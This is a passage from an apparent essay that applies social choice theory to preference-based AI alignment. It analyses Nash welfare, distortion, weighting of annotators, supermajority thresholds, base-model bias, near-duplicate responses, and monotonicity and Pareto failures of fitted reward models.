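They illustrate why this matters with one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, favours the first response, because for two people 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Comparisons between the two responses would still split evenly, just as they would if both were worth 2 to everyone. Halpern and colleagues add that the time an annotator takes to answer can also indicate how strong a preference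 is.

### How much welfare the missing information can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far methods fall short of a less demanding goal, high average utility. They assume that each person's utility u for each response lies between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses response y over response z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where η measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of the best achievable average utility.

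They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited data.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Let η = 5, and suppose 20 percent of people value response a at 1 and all other responses at 0. The remaining 80 percent value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses a over another response with probability σ(5), or about 99 percent. The majority chooses the other response with probability σ(0.5), or only about 62 percent. Response a therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons among the other responses also split evenly, because everyone is indifferent between them.

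Response a has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08. But every pair of responses splits evenly, so a method that uses one comparison per person can't identify a. If there are many responses, it will almost certainly select one of the others and achieve about 40 percent of the possible utility. The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens, so a preference ten times as strong moves the probability only about four times as far from one half.

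| Reliability η | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column applies to standard training with no limit on how far the model may move from its original version. With such a limit, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially in η, because the fitted reward can be wrong about two responses that annotators rarely compare with each other, and the limit can narrow the choice to those two. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't fit a reward, looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats on average in direct comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion matches the lower bound, with or without the limit.

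Asking each person for more comparisons doesn't necessarily help. With two or more comparisons per person, the same lower bound applies to a large class of rules that includes Borda and Nash learning. A more elaborate rule might do better by using the correlations between one person's answers, but that again requires knowing which answers came from the same person.

These bounds assume that each person supplies the same number of comparisons, so they don't include the effect of unequal workloads. Nash learning can't correct that effect. With no limit on how far the model may move, Nash learning on the 1,400 pooled comparisons would produce a model that always chooses candour, because candour wins 71 percent of them.

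Low distortion is also different from political equality. In the population above, a method with the lowest possible distortion would choose a response that is worthless to 80 percent of people, because the other 20 percent value it so much. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could accept this if the utilities measure real stakes, but a defender of equal votes could not.

### Counting each person once

The direct remedy for unequal workloads is to divide the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its annotator supplied. In the example, each comparison from a heavy labeller then weighs 1/500 and each one from a light labeller weighs 1/50. Everyone's total weight is 1, and the fitted lead is −1.39. A developer can instead cap the number of comparisons per person, but the result depends on the cap.

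| Method | Candour's share | Fitted lead | Comparisons used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 71% | +0.92 | 1,400 |
| Cap of 200 | 50% | 0 | 800 |
| Cap of 100 | 33% | −0.69 | 600 |
| Cap of 50 | 20% | −1.39 | 500 |
| Equal weight per person | 20% | −1.39 | 1,400 |

A cap treats people equally only if everyone reaches it. The cap of 200 produces a tie between two annotators and eight.

Both remedies add noise if annotators sometimes mark the wrong response by accident. With equal weights per person, a slip by a light labeller counts ten times as much as a slip by a heavy one, and the 1,400 comparisons are about as informative as 610 equally weighted ones. This loss of precision matters if the developer only wants to know what these ten people think. If the ten are a random sample from a larger population, however, the main source of error is the small number of people. Pooled training increases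 that error, because it is about as precise as an equally weighted sample of 3.8 people. Equal weighting keeps the precision of a sample of ten, so it can reduce the total error even though it uses the individual comparisons less efficiently.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also point out that if the developer may choose a different weight for each person on each query, pooled training can produce any weighted average of the annotators' preferences, including the one that maximises total welfare. With equal weights, at most one result reproduces the annotators' choice frequencies exactly. Equal weighting may therefore reduce total welfare, but it also prevents the developer from adjusting the weights to reach a preferred outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights concentrates power in whoever chooses them, and say that pooled training already makes such a choice implicitly.

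Equal weight per person also rewards people who open several accounts. Suppose one heavy labeller opens nine more accounts and divides 500 comparisons equally among the ten. The developer now sees 19 accounts, 11 of which favour candour, so candour wins with 58 percent. Under pooled training, splitting the accounts would not change the result, because the total number of comparisons stays the same.

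No formula for the weights avoids this problem. Let w(k) be the weight of an account with k comparisons. To ensure that splitting an account never increases its owner's total weight, w(j + k) must be at least w(j) + w(k) for all j and k. Then w(k) must be at least k times w(1), so someone with 500 comparisons needs at least 500 times the weight of someone with one. A developer who wants to count people therefore has to find out which accounts belong to the same person.

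Weighting annotators equally reduces their privacy. The weighting itself requires only a code for each annotator, but detecting duplicates may require identity documents or payment details. Even without a name, 500 linked judgments can reveal a person's religion or politics. The developer can reduce both problems by assigning everyone the same number of comparisons on each topic, but this requires recruiting more people or collecting less data.

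### A separate model for each person or group

A developer could also fit a model to each annotator and then combine the models with equal weight. The number of comparisons each person makes would then affect how accurately the developer knows their preferences, but not how much those preferences count. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual preferences for 2,387 annotators before comparing how different rules affect their welfare. They also show that, under their assumptions, a single model can match the average result of picking one of the annotators' ideal models at random, either exactly or to any desired precision.

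The difficulty is how little data each person provides. Even fifty comparisons on a single question leave a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, and a realistic model has many features to estimate. Halpern and colleagues regard a fully separate model for each user as infeasible with so little data. They describe methods that represent each person as a mixture of a few shared components, so that a handful of comparisons is enough to estimate that person's mixture. But if the developer learns the components from pooled data, heavy labellers will influence them most.

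If users can receive different answers, the developer can also train a policy that depends on which of several known groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an algorithm for this that collects one comparison from each user, so nobody counts more than once in training. As the number of users grows, the bound on distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population holds for every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the model is allowed to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

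Small groups require a much larger total sample, because the error for a group depends on how many of its members the developer samples. A group that makes up 1 percent of users needs a total sample about 50 times as large as a group that makes up half. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, both in training and when the system is in use. To mention the grant only to poor students, the college-admissions chatbot would need information about which students were poor.

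## Neutrality between responses

According to the argument from equality, a rule should be neutral between options because favouring an option also favours the people who want it. Whether this is unfair to anyone depends on what people should have equally.

Suppose five people choose between x and y, and x wins only if it gets at least four votes. If the other four people vote at random, a person's vote is decisive when exactly three of the others support x, which happens in 4 of the 16 possible cases. Everyone therefore has the same 25 percent chance of being decisive, whichever option they prefer. But a supporter of y gets their way in 15 of the 16 cases, and a supporter of x in only 5. Under majority rule, each would get their way in 11.

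The four-vote rule gives people equal power but unequal success. By Saunders's standard of equal influence, the supporters of x seem to have no complaint. Random ballot also gives people unequal chances of getting their way, but those chances depend only on how many people agree with them. Under the four-vote rule, three supporters are enough for y but not for x, so the supporters of x can reasonably ask why their side needs more people. Neutrality therefore bears on equality, although a biased rule may be justified if there is a good reason for the difference.

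### Supermajorities and defaults

In 2005, British Columbia held a referendum on an electoral system proposed by an assembly of 160 citizens. The government required it to win 60 percent of the vote across the province and a majority in 60 percent of the districts. Under the province-wide threshold, each vote against the proposal offset one and a half votes in favour. The proposal won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but failed because it received only 57.7 percent of the vote.

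In *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg argues that the losing side in such cases has a complaint about the procedure itself. She holds that equal respect requires a democracy to presume that citizens' judgments, including those about their own interests, have equal merit. A supermajority rule weighs those judgments unequally, so she thinks majority rule should be the default.

One reply is that anyone might end up in the minority that blocks a change. In *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a review of the book in The New Republic, the law professor Adrian Vermeule grants that the rule is equal in this thin sense before anyone votes. But he says that people can usually tell in advance whom it will help, and that those who benefit from the status quo often want it most. The reply works better for a new club whose members can't predict their future disagreements. In *Melissa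 Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, Posner objects that almost all clubs, companies and charities, which people join voluntarily, use supermajority rules. This is some evidence that people find such rules acceptable, but a province is much harder to leave than a club.

A supermajority threshold protects whatever is already law. Many people defend supermajorities as a protection for rights, but a minority that the law oppresses is better off with a low threshold. In May 2008, California's supreme court recognised a right to same-sex marriage, and in November voters removed it from the state constitution with 52.3 percent of the vote. A 60 percent threshold would have saved it. But a high threshold also blocked the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed American women and men equal legal rights. It failed in 1982 because only 35 states had ratified it and it needed 38. By Schwartzberg's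 count, it fell short by seven votes in three state senates.

The political scientist Przeworski points out that a supermajority rule need not favor the status quo. A legislature could, for instance, let a law lapse unless 60 percent vote to keep it. Anyone who defends a biased rule therefore has to defend both the threshold and the choice of default. Przeworski mentions two possible reasons for such a bias: some errors are worse than others, such as convicting an innocent person, and people may prefer a known situation to an uncertain one. Schwartzberg accepts the first reason in the case of juries.

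Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, a response to Vermeule, holds that a violation of neutrality shows only that the bias needs a justification. Its example is a three-fifths requirement for government spending, which might offset the influence of special interests. It also compares supermajority rules to the steps overeaters take to make food harder to get. The first point is right, but the comparison is weak because those overeaters restrain only themselves, while a supermajority rule lets some people restrain others.

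Unequal stakes can supply a justification that doesn't depend on the status quo. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, an experimental study, explains that the threshold for an option should generally rise with how strongly its opponents are likely to feel. Suppose each supporter of a change gains G and each opponent loses L. If a share s of people support it, the total gain exceeds the total loss when

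s · G > (1 − s) · L, or s > L / (G + L).

When the stakes are equal, the threshold is one half. Removing the warning about skipping meals harms each insulin user 20 times as much as it benefits anyone else, so the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 percent. Only 90 of the 100 users want it removed, so the warning stays.

Weighting votes by stakes gave the same result, but it required the developer to find out who takes insulin. The threshold is anonymous and needs only an estimate for the group as a whole. But it makes every vote for the warning count 20 times as much, including the votes of people with nothing at stake. Five users who just like warnings could keep it in place. In the experiment, participants chose a voting rule before they knew how much they would value a project. They adjusted the rule in the right direction but stayed too close to equal treatment of the two options, which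 left minorities with too little protection.

### Excluding responses in advance

A developer can also exclude a response altogether, which amounts to a threshold that no vote can reach. Suppose a user asks how to track a former partner's phone in secret, and seven of ten annotators prefer an answer with instructions. The developer has excluded such answers in advance. Among the remaining responses, the aggregation rule can still be neutral. But if the list includes the instructions, the procedure violates neutrality. (It also violates Pareto, and Sen's theorem makes this conflict between unanimous preferences and individual rights more general.)

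The case for exclusion starts from the former partner, who has the most to lose and no vote. If the annotators decided, the former partner's safety would depend on the opinions of ten strangers. Schwartzberg describes a view on which liberal rights express equal respect for citizens better than any voting procedure does, and she concedes that majority rule can produce injustice. She also allows that a small set of civil and political rights that protect people's capacity for critical judgment might justify a biased rule. On the rights-based view, the exclusion doesn't wrong the seven annotators, because being another person's equal doesn't include the power to have that person followed.

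The case against exclusion begins with the developer's power to decide what counts as harmful. The developer's judgment settles the matter before anyone else votes, rather than counting as one vote among eleven. A developer with this power could also exclude criticism of a government or frank information about drug doses. Excluding a response can change the result even if that response was unlikely to win. In the business-plan example, removing the refusal as unhelpful would have made the candid answer the Borda winner instead of the cautious one. Dahl includes control of the agenda among his criteria for democracy because it can change results in this way.

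Asking people to vote on the exclusions doesn't remove the difficulty. The seven annotators who want the tracking instructions could vote against excluding them, just as California's voters removed a right that a court had recognised. Some developers train models on a written list of principles, called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues note that such a list itself comes from combining people's preferences over principles, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

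The argument from equal respect is strongest where one person would use the response against another who had no say. It is much weaker when the only person at risk is the one who asks. An adult who wants tips on skipping meals and knows the dangers might reasonably object that the developer has overruled them for their own good. The argument is also weaker where people disagree about whether a response is harmful, because the developer is only one party to that dispute but settles it by excluding the response. Publishing the exclusions and letting people contest them would make this power easier to check, but the developer would still have more say than anyone else.

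### The base model's head start

Even a developer who excludes nothing favours some responses, because training starts from a model that already writes some of them far more often than others. The trained model's probability for a response is again proportional to its original, or base, probability times e^(β·r). Suppose the base model gives the first of two responses 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, while 60 percent of people prefer the second. The second response's reward is then higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the two responses have weights of

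0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3,

so the second response appears 0.3/1.1 of the time, or about 27 percent. If everyone reversed their preferences, neutrality would require the first response to appear 27 percent of the time. In fact it would appear 86 percent of the time.

The base model works like a supermajority requirement. The second response appears more often than the first only if the share s of people who prefer it satisfies

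(s / (1 − s))^β > 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

| Training strength β | Support the second response needs to appear half the time | How often it appears with 60% support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 27% |
| 2 | 67% | 36% |
| 5 | 57% | 65% |
| 10 | 53% | 94% |

Stronger training lowers the threshold, but it also makes the minority's preferred response rarer, as it did when the base probabilities were equal.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this bias persists even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The trained model matches those preferences in general only if β = 1 and the base model gives every valid response the same probability, which no real language model does. The paper also compares pairs of responses from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the base model gave one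 response nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The paper suggests that length may be partly responsible, since a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, which makes long responses much less likely. If the base model is 99 times as likely to produce one response as another and β = 1, the less likely response needs 99 percent support to appear as often as the other.

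Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, which removes the base probability from the formula. In the example, the second response would then appear 60 percent of the time. However, this would give nonsense the same starting chance as real sentences, so in practice they keep the usual penalty for responses whose base probability is below a cutoff. In their experiments, this reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29 percent for Llama and 41 percent for OPT. But the cutoff again favours what the base model already writes. With a cutoff of 0.3 in the example, only the second response would keep the penalty. Its weight would stay at 0.3 while the first response's weight rose to 1, so the second would appear 23 percent of the time, less often than under standard training.

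Developers use the penalty because a model trained too hard to maximise reward can exploit errors in the reward model. Przeworski mentions this kind of reason, a preference for what is already known. It justifies favouring fluent text over nonsense, but it doesn't explain why one of two fluent answers should need 80 percent support. The penalty benefits people who happen to like what the base model already tends to write.

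Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and this base model can affect the rewards too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same comparisons, so the difference couldn't have come from the annotators.

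Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing before it closed. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of that gap, but did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. The controlled experiments used small models and examined only two groups of values, so they don't show how large the effect is in commercial systems. But they do show that annotators aren't the only source of the rewards. If nobody has compared two responses with each other or with anything else, a neutral rule must rank them equally, whereas a reward model gives them different scores based partly on the model it started from.

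### Near-duplicate responses

Even under a neutral rule, the result can depend on which responses are included. Suppose three people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, where C is a near-copy of B with slightly worse wording. Without C, A beats B by three to two. With C included, a Borda count that gives two points for first place and one for second gives A 6 points, B 7 and C 2, so B wins.

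The Borda rule treats all three responses alike, so neutrality does not rule out this result. B wins because all five people prefer it to its inferior copy. Supporters of A could make A win again by adding a slightly worse version of A. Bradley–Terry fitting has the same weakness, since it ranks responses by their Borda scores when the rewards are unconstrained. This can happen without anyone manipulating the list. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models tend to produce many versions of a few basic answers, with different wording or a different order of points, and the number of versions depends partly on how the developer samples them.

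Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that adding a near-copy of a response should barely change any existing reward, and that the copy should get almost the same reward as the original. They assume people are almost indifferent between near-copies, which isn't true of the five people above, who all prefer B to C. But they show that standard training fails even when this assumption holds. In their example, 64 percent of comparisons favour a over b, 64 percent favour b over c, and 55 percent favour c over a.

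| Response | Average share without the copy | Average share with an exact copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.48 |

These averages count a response's comparison with itself as half a win. Adding the copy makes b the winner, because b does well against c and is now compared with two versions of c.

Their solution weights each response by how distinctive it is. The developer represents every possible response as a point in a space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other response on the list. In one illustration, the space is a square with responses at three corners, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third and fourth responses share the remaining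 0.42.

Training weights each comparison by the product of the two responses' weights. The fitted rewards rank responses by a weighted average of their shares, in which beating a distinctive response counts for more than beating one of several copies. If a, b and c each start with a weight of one third, the two copies of c get one sixth each, and a wins again, by 0.53 to 0.50. Procaccia and colleagues prove that their method is robust to near-copies if people's rewards change only gradually with the distance between responses and the data accurately reflect the population's preferences.

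The weighting doesn't necessarily help the five people who all prefer B to C. If B and C share half the total weight equally, B still wins, with 0.575 to A's 0.55. This could easily happen, because annotators may all notice a typing error and choose the version without it, even if they hardly care about the difference.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested their method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When near-copies were added, standard training switched from rewarding romance most to rewarding art most, while the rewards under their method stayed about the same. The test used a single prompt and simulated annotators, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

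The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the chosen representation of responses, distance and space of possible responses. These choices can determine the winner even when the list contains no copies. Suppose the developer's measure places a and b close together, so that each has a weight of one quarter and c has a weight of one half. Then b wins with 0.535 to a's 0.51, although no vote has changed.

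With three or more responses, this weighting can itself violate neutrality. If everyone exchanges a and c in their preferences while the weights stay the same, c wins, but neutrality requires b to win as before. Requiring responses to exchange their positions in the space along with their names restores a form of neutrality, but the argument is then about which positions are correct.

Two responses about skipping meals might be identical except that one warns people who take insulin. A measure based on wording would probably treat them as near-copies, although leaving out the warning could put some users in hospital. A developer could ask annotators which responses they consider equivalent, but people who take insulin would probably answer differently from people who don't, and the developer would have to combine those judgments too.

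## Monotonicity, participation and Pareto

Annotators who mark a response as better expect the mark to help that response. The argument from equality relies on the same idea, that people's input must count in the direction they intend. Monotonicity applies this idea to someone who changes a report (May's positive responsiveness is a stronger version), and participation applies it to someone who decides whether to report at all. Pareto covers the case where everyone has the same preference. Common training methods can violate all three conditions.

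### When a mark lowers the response it supports

Bradley–Terry fitting is monotone if every response has its own free reward. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves this for a family of such methods. But with separate rewards, a response that nobody has compared keeps a reward of zero, so the method can't score new text. Developers therefore compute rewards from features that many responses share.

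*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two features to show that when responses share features, marking one as better can lower its reward. Suppose the features are bluntness and hedging, and a response's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The candid answer has one unit of bluntness, a harsh answer has two, and the cautious answer has one unit of hedging. An annotator compares the candid and harsh answers and marks the candid one as better. Because the rejected answer is blunter, training lowers the weight on bluntness, which also lowers the candid answer's reward.

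If both weights start at zero and the penalty is half the sum of their squares, the new weight w on bluntness minimises

w²/2 + log(1 + e^w),

which gives w ≈ −0.40. The table shows how often a trained model would give each answer if the original model gave all three equally often and β = 1.

| Answer | Bluntness | Hedging | Reward after the mark | Frequency before | Frequency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
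| Candid | 1 | 0 | −0.40 | 33% | 32% |
| Harsh | 2 | 0 | −0.80 | 33% | 21% |
| Cautious | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 47% |

The mark helped the candid answer against the harsh one, but it helped the cautious answer more, although the annotator never saw it.

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, analyse the general case, including large language models. Let g(y) be the list of how much response y's score changes when each parameter of the model increases slightly. After a small training step on a comparison that favours y over z,

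change in y's score ∝ g(y) · (g(y) − g(z)),

change in y's lead over z ∝ (g(y) − g(z)) · (g(y) − g(z)).

The second expression is a sum of squares, so the lead never shrinks. The first is negative when the scores of y and z depend on the same parameters and z's score depends on them more strongly. In the example, g(y) is the list of features, so the candid answer's score falls in proportion to (1, 0) · (−1, 0) = −1, while its lead over the harsh answer grows in proportion to +1.

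To see whether this happens in practice, Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation. They recorded the scores of both responses before and after each training step. The preferred response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose. Instruction-trained models seemed more prone to this than base models, though the difference was far from consistent.

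They also prove that the lead moves in the right direction when a developer adds a comparison with a very small weight and retrains the model to the nearest optimum. The proof needs mild assumptions that some methods don't meet. One popular method pulls every lead towards 1, so an extra comparison can shrink a lead that is already above 1. A guarantee for the preferred response's own score is much harder to get. Their sufficient condition is that a push on any response's score moves that score at least as much as it moves any other, and they think this is very unlikely to hold across the enormous number of possible responses.

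With only two responses, the ranking depends only on which one leads, so a guarantee about leads is enough for monotonicity. With three, the candid answer can gain on the harsh one and still fall behind the cautious one.

### Features that keep marks from backfiring

Fageot and colleagues looked for linear models that can score new responses and are still monotone. They compare training to the flow of heat, with a response's score as its temperature. Each comparison moves heat from the rejected response to the preferred one, and some of that heat then spreads to similar responses. If the features make scores spread in this way, a comparison never lowers the preferred response's score.

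Their sufficient condition concerns the table of overlaps between responses, where each overlap is the dot product of two responses' features. When any positive number λ is added to the diagonal and the table is inverted, the off-diagonal entries must be zero or negative and every row must have a positive sum. The candid and harsh answers fail this test; with λ = 0.5, the harsh answer's row sums to about −0.18.

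Monotonicity holds if each response belongs to exactly one category and its reward is the category's score plus a score of its own. A comparison between two responses in the same category changes only their own scores, and a comparison across categories also raises the score of the preferred response's category. Fageot and colleagues give the example of videos sorted by YouTube channel, where a new video can start with its channel's score. But qualities such as bluntness come in degrees and overlap with other qualities, so they don't sort responses into disjoint categories.

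A developer can also give each response an extra feature that no other response has. In the bluntness example, if this feature has size s, the mark changes the candid answer's reward in proportion to s² − 1, so the reward rises only when s is greater than 1. In simulations with random features, adding an extra feature for each response made monotonicity much more likely. Without these additions, monotonicity was rare when responses far outnumbered features, as they usually do for language models.

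It is debatable whether a developer should want this guarantee. If training is estimation, a preference for the less blunt of two answers is evidence that the annotator dislikes bluntness, and it can be reasonable to lower the candid answer's reward relative to that of an answer that isn't blunt at all. But if the mark is a vote, the annotator has made the candid answer less likely by voting for it. The estimate may also be wrong. Suppose the annotator slightly dislikes bluntness but dislikes hedging much more, and so ranks the candid answer first, the harsh one second and the cautious one last. If the annotator also compares the candid answer with the cautious one, the fitted rewards become −0.07, −0.14 and −0.41 respectively, which matches this ranking. Whether the first mark helps or harms the annotator therefore depends on which other pairs the developer shows.

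### Participation and the no-show paradox

Participation, under which stating your preferences never makes you worse off, takes this form in the notation of Bachmann and colleagues, where ≽ᵢ means "at least as good by person i's own standards":

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ≽ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ).

The annotator who compared only the candid and harsh answers would have done better not to take part. Taking part lowered their chance of getting their favourite answer from 33 to 32 percent, and their chance of getting one of their top two from 67 to 53 percent. Fageot and colleagues warn that users who notice such effects may want to withdraw their data or start to report their preferences tactically.

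Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox. Suppose nine annotators rank three answers, and the developer eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, then holds a majority vote between the other two. Two annotators rank them candid, cautious, refusal; three rank them cautious, refusal, candid; and four put the refusal first. The candid answer is eliminated, and the cautious one beats the refusal by five to four. If two more annotators join and also rank the answers candid, cautious, refusal, the candid answer has four first places, the cautious one three and the refusal four. The cautious answer is now eliminated, and the refusal beats the candid answer by seven to four. Because the two newcomers took part, their last choice wins instead of their second.

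The Borda rule avoids the paradox when people submit full rankings. Each new ranking gives more points to the options it places higher, so an option can overtake the old winner only if the new voter prefers it. But Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four options and enough voters, the paradox can occur under every single-winner rule that always selects the option that beats all others by majority, if there is one. The Copeland rule is one of these once it has a way to break ties, and training follows it when developers keep only the majority label for each pair.

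Annotators rarely submit full rankings, and with partial rankings the participation criterion can fail even if each response's reward can be set independently. Suppose the cautious answer is just ahead of the refusal, the candid answer is far behind, and a newcomer prefers the candid answer to the cautious one and the cautious one to the refusal. If the developer shows the newcomer only the candid and cautious answers, an honest choice raises the candid answer's reward and lowers the cautious answer's, so the refusal now ranks first. Taking part has given the newcomer their least preferred outcome, even though the training is monotone.

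Bachmann and colleagues point to another danger, which doesn't depend on any voting rule. A system may use what people say about themselves against their interests. For example, if a customer tells a shop's chatbot that they urgently need a heater, the shop could use this to show them more expensive ones.

Such complex systems can't be expected to give a perfect guarantee, so Bachmann and colleagues propose testing many inputs and counting how often each person does at least as well when their preferences are included as when they are left out. This count would depend heavily on the test inputs. It also would not measure equality between people, because a system could get a perfect score while helping one person a great deal and everyone else not at all.

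### What Pareto leaves open

A dictatorship meets the Pareto condition, because if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the dictator. It is also monotone and satisfies participation, since nobody else's report affects the outcome. Bachmann and colleagues state a stronger version, Pareto efficiency, which rules out an outcome if some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. They note that even this version isn't about fairness, since an efficient outcome can be ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else.

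The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 how much Pareto can establish together with strong assumptions about rationality. Suppose each person ranks lotteries over the options by expected utility, where uᵢ is person i's utility, and the collective ranking also maximises the expected value of some function W. If the collective ranking is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, then

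W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant.

If a unanimous strict preference must also prevail, we can choose weights that are all zero or positive, with at least one positive.

The proof starts from the list of everyone's expected utilities for a lottery. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so they must have the same collective value W. W therefore depends only on this list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two, and W must also be the average of its values for the two. The same holds for any other odds, with weighted averages, so W must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

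The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Suppose a candid answer gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, a cautious one gives them 0 and 1, and a compromise gives each of them 0.6. With equal weights, the compromise ranks highest. If the first person has 90 percent of the weight, the candid answer ranks highest, with 0.9 against 0.6 for the compromise. Both choices satisfy Pareto. Equal weights also have no meaning until someone decides how the two utility scales compare, because doubling one person's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves W the same. Harsanyi defended equal weights, but he needed further assumptions to derive them.

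When people disagree, a developer can tell those who lose that others wanted something else. Violating Pareto seems so bad because it removes this justification. If all ten annotators prefer the candid answer and training favours the cautious one, each can complain that the result serves nobody's stated preference. This is disrespectful to all of them, but it treats none of them worse than the others. Any inequality is between the annotators and the developer, whose method has overridden them all. Bachmann and colleagues suggest a practical check based on this idea, comparing a system's output with what it would have produced without stakeholder input. If everyone prefers the output produced without their input, asking them has made things worse for them all.

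### Training that reverses a unanimous preference

Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies Pareto when each response has its own free reward and everyone compares every pair. The rewards then rank responses by Borda score, a result that Halpern and colleagues survey. If everyone ranks y above z, anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to it, so y has the higher Borda score and the higher reward.

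Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that linear rewards don't have this guarantee. For a wide class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry one, there are cases in which every annotator prefers one response and the fitted reward favours the other. This happens even though every annotator's own ranking is linear in the same features. (One number in their proof is wrong, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that it can be corrected without affecting the theorem.)

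An example with the same geometry shows how this happens. Ten annotators judge answers by their detail and clarity, both measured relative to a short answer. Six value a unit of detail as much as a unit of clarity. The other four want less detail and don't care about clarity. All ten compare the long, medium and short answers, but nobody compares the summary with any of them.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four | Fitted reward |
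|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.27 |

Each of the three pairs splits six to four in favour of the longer answer, so the fit spaces the three answers' rewards evenly, 0.27 apart. The long and medium answers differ only by one unit of detail, so that unit is worth 0.27. The medium answer also has one more unit of detail than the short one, which accounts for the whole gap between them, so clarity gets a weight of zero. The summary has less detail than the short answer, so the fit ranks it lower. Yet all ten annotators would prefer the summary, the six because it is much clearer and the four because it has less detail.

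The theorem of Ge and colleagues is stronger because it covers responses that everyone has compared. Suppose the fourth answer differs from the short one by only −0.001 units of detail and +0.0015 units of clarity, and all ten annotators still compare the two and choose the fourth. The answers are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order hardly changes the loss, so the six-to-four splits on the other pairs mostly determine the weights. Detail gets a weight of about 0.20 and clarity about 0.10, which puts the fourth answer slightly below the short one.

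Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) describe this as a limited budget in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss for someone, so disagreement keeps the weights small. More frequent comparisons, and those with larger differences, have more influence on how training uses these limited weights. An explicit limit on the weights can have the same effect with a single annotator, and the fit then reverses that annotator's own preference.

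Harsanyi's formula also explains what is wrong with the fitted weights in the table. If there is anything that all annotators would agree on, a linear reward respects every possible unanimous preference exactly when its weights are a sum of the annotators' weights, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. The weights on detail and clarity are (1, 1) for the six annotators and (−1, 0) for the others, and no such sum gives (0.27, 0). The clarity weight is zero only if the six have a multiplier of zero, but then the detail weight can't be positive. A developer who knew every annotator's weights could avoid the problem by adding them up, but would have to decide how much each person counts.

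### Unanimity beyond the observed comparisons

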